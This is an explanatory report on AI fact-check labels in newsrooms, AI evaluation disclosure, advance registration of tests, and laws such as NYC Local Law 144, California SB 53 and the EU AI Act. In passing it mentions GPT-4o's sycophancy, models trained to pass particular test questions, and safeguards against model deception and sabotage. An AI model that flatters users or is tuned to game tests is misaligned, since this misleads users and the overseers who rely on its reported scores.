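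| Interpretation | Do the facts support words such as "soaring"? | The editor sees a comment and decides |

Suppose 5% of articles have a wrong name or quotation, and a check catches 90% of these while wrongly failing 2% of the others. Of 1,000 articles, the check would hold back 64, of which 45 (70%) would contain a real error. Now suppose 10% of articles contain a misleading interpretation, and a second check catches half of these but wrongly flags 20% of the others. Of 1,000 articles, it would flag 230, but only 50 of those (22%) correctly. An editor could skim these flags as comments, but if they blocked publication, the staff would soon demand an end to the gate.

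The software would have held the water article because it found no record of the mayor calling the price rise "indefensible". An editor other than the writer could override the hold by entering their name and a reason. To protect a confidential source, the editor could confirm that they had read the reporter's notes instead of uploading them. The 40% figure would not yet block release, but the editor would see the utility's 14% tariff beside it while dealing with the quotation. A passage from the source is more useful here than a percentage score. In the European Journalism Observatory's *Fact-checking*, practitioners report that statements such as "60–70% AI-generated" are difficult to communicate.

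Any change to a quotation, a name or the headline would trigger a new check of that part. If the software stopped working, a second journalist would compare the quotations and names by hand. This is realistic even for a busy newsroom. The German news agency dpa publishes around 1,100 reports a day across its main German and regional services, and says at least two of its journalists read and edit every item.

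Once a week, somebody outside the news desk would read every override and recheck a few articles that passed. That person should also watch for reporters who avoid the gate. A reporter who can't find the recording may replace the quotation with a paraphrase such as "the mayor criticised the rise", which the software won't check because it has no quotation marks. If quotations become rarer after the site introduces the gate, the site should extend the rule to statements that an article attributes to a named person.

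## Disclosure rules and legal penalties

If a newsroom blocks articles that fail its AI fact-check but prints only "AI fact-checked" under the ones it publishes, readers can't tell it from a site that publishes all the articles that fail. The newsroom has to disclose more to get credit for its care, and some laws now require organisations to do so.

### What a badge should disclose

The table lists ten items that a full label would contain. The entries are for the article on water prices, assuming it made nine other factual claims and all nine matched their sources.

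| Item | What a reader could miss without it | Entry for the water article |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The software checked only the spelling | Every factual claim must match a public source |
| Scope | The software skipped the quotations | 11 claims in the text, but not the headline |
| Version | Somebody rewrote the article after the check | Third draft, the same as the published text |
| Date | The facts have changed since | 4 March, 5.42 p.m. |
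| Threshold | A score of 82% counts as a fail | All 11 claims must match |
| Verdict | The article failed | Fail, with 9 of 11 |
| Number of runs | The pass came on the fifth attempt | One |
| Unresolved failures | The error is in the main claim | The tariff shows a 14% rise; no record of the mayor's remark |
| Override | Nobody took responsibility for publishing | The evening editor's name and reason |
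| Who checked | The model that wrote the article also checked it | A separate model that did not write the article |

Few readers would go through all this under a headline, so most of it belongs on a linked page. The label itself could be much shorter:

> Two of the 11 factual claims in this article, the 40% rise in bills and the mayor's quotation, did not match our sources. Our evening editor decided to publish the article.

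Hardly any editor would print that. Most would change the 40% to 14% and look for a recording of the mayor. The check would still be advisory, since the editor could publish anyway, but an honest label would probably embarrass the editor into correcting the article.

Readers can't tell from one article's label, even a full one, whether the check is binding. An article that passes on the first run gets the same label whether the site holds back failures or ignores them. Readers also need totals, such as "In March, 64 articles failed. Reporters corrected 49, editors overrode the check on nine, and we dropped six."

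Small totals are weak evidence. If ten articles failed and the site released none of them unchanged, its long-run override rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After 60 failures without an override, the upper limit is about 5%.

### Evaluation Cards

An AI developer has more to disclose than a newspaper because it may report dozens of tests for one model. Reuel and colleagues designed the Evaluation Cards format to present this information in a standard order, and they used it in their survey of published scores. They based the format on 52 papers about evaluation and on interviews with people who run or use tests. The format covers a test's design, preparation, execution, upkeep and publication.

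Evaluators have rarely adopted new forms they must fill in by hand, so software builds most of each card from existing databases. It traces every score through five levels, from a family of tests down to a particular measure. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one test in that family. Four accompanying signals show whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other results.

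The format is strongest on the standard, scope, version, verdict and tester. It is weaker on items that show whether a verdict had any effect, because the framework covers the test and its publication but not the decision to release the model. A customer could learn from a complete card how a model scored, but not whether a lower score would have stopped the launch. Reuel and colleagues also leave pre-test commitments to separate registration systems, because such commitments seldom appear in published documents.

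### Registering tests in advance

Advance registration could work like this for an AI model:

1. Before testing, the developer files a plan with an outside registry. It names the model version, the tests, the number of runs and the threshold.
2. The registry dates the plan and publishes it. If the test questions must stay secret, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the plan, which lets anyone confirm later that nobody has altered it.
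3. The developer runs the tests.
4. By a fixed deadline, it publishes every registered result, including fails and tests that it abandoned.

Suppose a developer can choose among eight versions of a safety test, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each one. If the developer runs all eight and publishes only the best result, it can show a pass 83% of the time. If it must register one version in advance, the chance falls to 20%. If it may run all eight but must publish every result, readers will typically see one or two passes and six or seven fails.

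Customers can also use a register to see how many tests the developer planned, which Milgrom's buyer needs to know to be suspicious of missing results.

A developer could get around a register by running the test privately, changing the model until it passes and only then filing the plan. The changes are welcome if they fix the fault, but the developer may have trained the model to pass those particular questions. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has filed the plan. Registration also doesn't help with faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025. Developers should therefore be free to publish unregistered results too, as long as they label them as unregistered.

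### What compulsory disclosure can cost

A duty to publish failures gives a firm a reason not to look for them. Suppose a company thinks its product has a 20% chance of failing a test. Knowing the result is worth $100,000 to the company, but a published failure would cost it $1 million in lost sales and lawsuits. It would run the test if it could keep the result private. If it had to publish the result, the expected cost would be $200,000, which is more than the result is worth, so it would prefer not to run the test.

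*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes this problem as deliberate ignorance. An employer that publishes evidence of bias may be giving lawyers material for a discrimination case, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish voluntarily. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the software. It is unclear whether that helps applicants, since human recruiters may be just as biased and no law requires employers to publish figures on recruiters' bias.

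A legislature can reduce the problem by making the test compulsory, so that refusing to run it is an offence. It can also let firms report some results confidentially to a regulator, though the public then has to trust the regulator.

People also don't read long disclosures. In the experiments on AI answers, they rarely checked the citations, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits that New York requires. The short label therefore has to include the verdict. The full record is still worth publishing for journalists, competitors and regulators, who have more reason to read it.

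### What the law requires

Different laws enforce different parts of this. The table compares US deception law, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, California's SB 53 on the most powerful AI models, and two parts of the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Must there be a check? | Must the verdict be public? | Must a fail change anything? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | No, but claims need evidence | No | The seller must drop claims it can't support | Often an order first, then fines for breaking it |
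| Local Law 144 | Yes, every year | Yes, in summary | No | Up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| SB 53 | Yes, under the developer's own framework | Yes, in summary | Only if the framework promises it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, before sale | No, only a declaration and a mark | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
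| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Mostly no; the regulator sees it | The developer must reduce serious risks | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Workado's 98% claim

Workado sold software for distinguishing AI-written text from human writing and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the agency's complaint that Workado had no reliable evidence for this claim. The detector's model was suited only to academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing text. Its accuracy was about 53% on non-academic AI-generated text.

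An FTC official said an AI-text detector "did no better than a coin toss", according to the FTC's announcement. If 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught, whether the official was right depends on how often it also flagged human-written ones. A flag would multiply the odds that a text was AI-written by more than ten if the detector wrongly flagged only 5% of human texts, but would be almost no evidence if it flagged half of them. A label that gives one accuracy figure should therefore specify which errors the figure counts.

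The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work without reliable evidence, which it must keep. The proposed order also required it to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Workado had to email its customers a letter drafted by the FTC, which CyberScoop quotes, but it did not formally admit wrongdoing. The FTC lists no fine among the terms. If companies are fined only after they break an order, as in this case, a first false claim may cost them little.

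The case against Workado was fairly easy to make because the company's number could be tested. The label "AI fact-checked" is much harder to attack when software did check the article. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a literally true claim can still be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. But the agency would need to show that readers take the label to mean the article passed, and hardly any experiments have tested this. An American court might also treat a newspaper's label on its own articles as protected speech.

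Deception law can make a vague label safer for a publisher than a precise one, because a precise label is easier to prove false. If a publisher prints "9 of 11 claims match a public source" and that count is wrong, anyone can show it. Laws that require specific information avoid this problem by making the vague label an offence too.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen job applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023.

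The auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects members of that group with how often it selects members of the most successful one:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2%, and seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. The women's impact ratio is 0.79. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. With so few applicants, one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have left these women out of the ratios, because the rules allow this for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

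The published summary must give the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates and the ratios. That makes it a fairly detailed outcome label. But it does not have to include a threshold, the auditor's name or the results of earlier audits. Since the law requires only the most recent audit, an employer that disliked one result could apparently commission another audit and publish that instead.

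The law makes the audit compulsory but does not require employers to take any specific action on a bad result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms this, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The city apparently expected publicity to push employers to act.

The public has had few disclosures to examine. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

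Employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight is not covered, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If 10% did, 18 published audits would mean that 46% of those employers had complied, but if half did, the figure would be 9%.

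Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that the law did not apply to them. New York has no central collection of audits, which makes it harder to tell these explanations apart.

The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*) and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Among 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation and the Comptroller's team found 17 (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when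 employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about.

An employer with a bad audit may also find it cheaper to hide the result than to publish it, because a discrimination suit based on a published audit could cost far more than the fines. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones between $500 and $1,500, and *Null Compliance* puts the yearly maximum at $547,500. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected cost is about $32,000 a year, and only for companies the city examines.

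### Holding developers to their own rules in California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds and how it reviews the results before releasing a model.

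With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer can publish this summary in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

These duties cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. The framework duty therefore does not cover most of the scores in a system card, such as those for sycophancy.

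SB 53 could turn a voluntary promise into a binding check. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain threshold without special safeguards, doing so is an offence. But the state sets no threshold, so a developer with a vague framework has fewer commitments it could violate.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI placed in its High category for cybersecurity. The dispute was over the wording of OpenAI's framework, which the Midas Project read as requiring protection against deception and sabotage by any model in that category. The group said OpenAI had not put that protection in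 place.

OpenAI replied that this protection was necessary only for models that can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalties, would not say whether there was an investigation.

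OpenAI's reading of the framework may have been sincere, but the good-faith exception covers only statements, not failures to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, which would be less open to dispute if the rule had included a number.

Developers may also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to allow a developer to relax a threshold, release a model that would have failed under the old one, and explain the change up to a month later. The public would still eventually see both versions and could compare the dates.

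The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. The protection for whistleblowers may matter more, because employees who assess serious safety risks can report a violation to the Attorney General and are among the few people who would know about an unrecorded override.

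*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach as a first step. It argues that companies should design their own safeguards because they know the most about the technology, while the government collects evidence and verifies their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

California has since added rules for auditors without requiring any audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November 2026, the state released recommendations that would go much further, including safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework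 is getting even stronger*, 2026). No California law yet sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some checks a condition of sale. It lists eight areas in which AI is high-risk, including hiring, education and law enforcement. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, which compares the system and its documentation with the Act's requirements. If the system meets them, the provider signs a declaration, adds the CE mark found on many European products and registers the system. A provider that later finds a fault must correct it, withdraw the system or recall it.

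The CE mark is only a label, but it can still be informative because it is illegal to sell a high-risk system that hasn't passed an assessment. The mark is weaker because providers in most high-risk areas, including hiring, assess their own systems. The requirements also leave room for judgement. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider is the first to decide what that means.

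These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2028. Once the duties apply, a company that repurposes somebody else's AI for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have more duties than it expects.

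The rules for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude are already in force. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, and reduce any serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set limits on acceptable risk in advance, go ahead only if a model stays within them, and report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, or nothing. As under SB 53, the developer chooses the limits, but here a regulator sees its reasoning. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, fining a developer or restricting a model's sale.

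Article 50, which took effect on the same date, is the most relevant part for newsrooms. Publishers must disclose when AI has generated a text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption rewards real editing, but it also gives publishers a legal reason to claim a human review that barely happened. If a European site approved its stories within seconds, as Acutus typically did, a regulator would have to decide whether that counted as a review.
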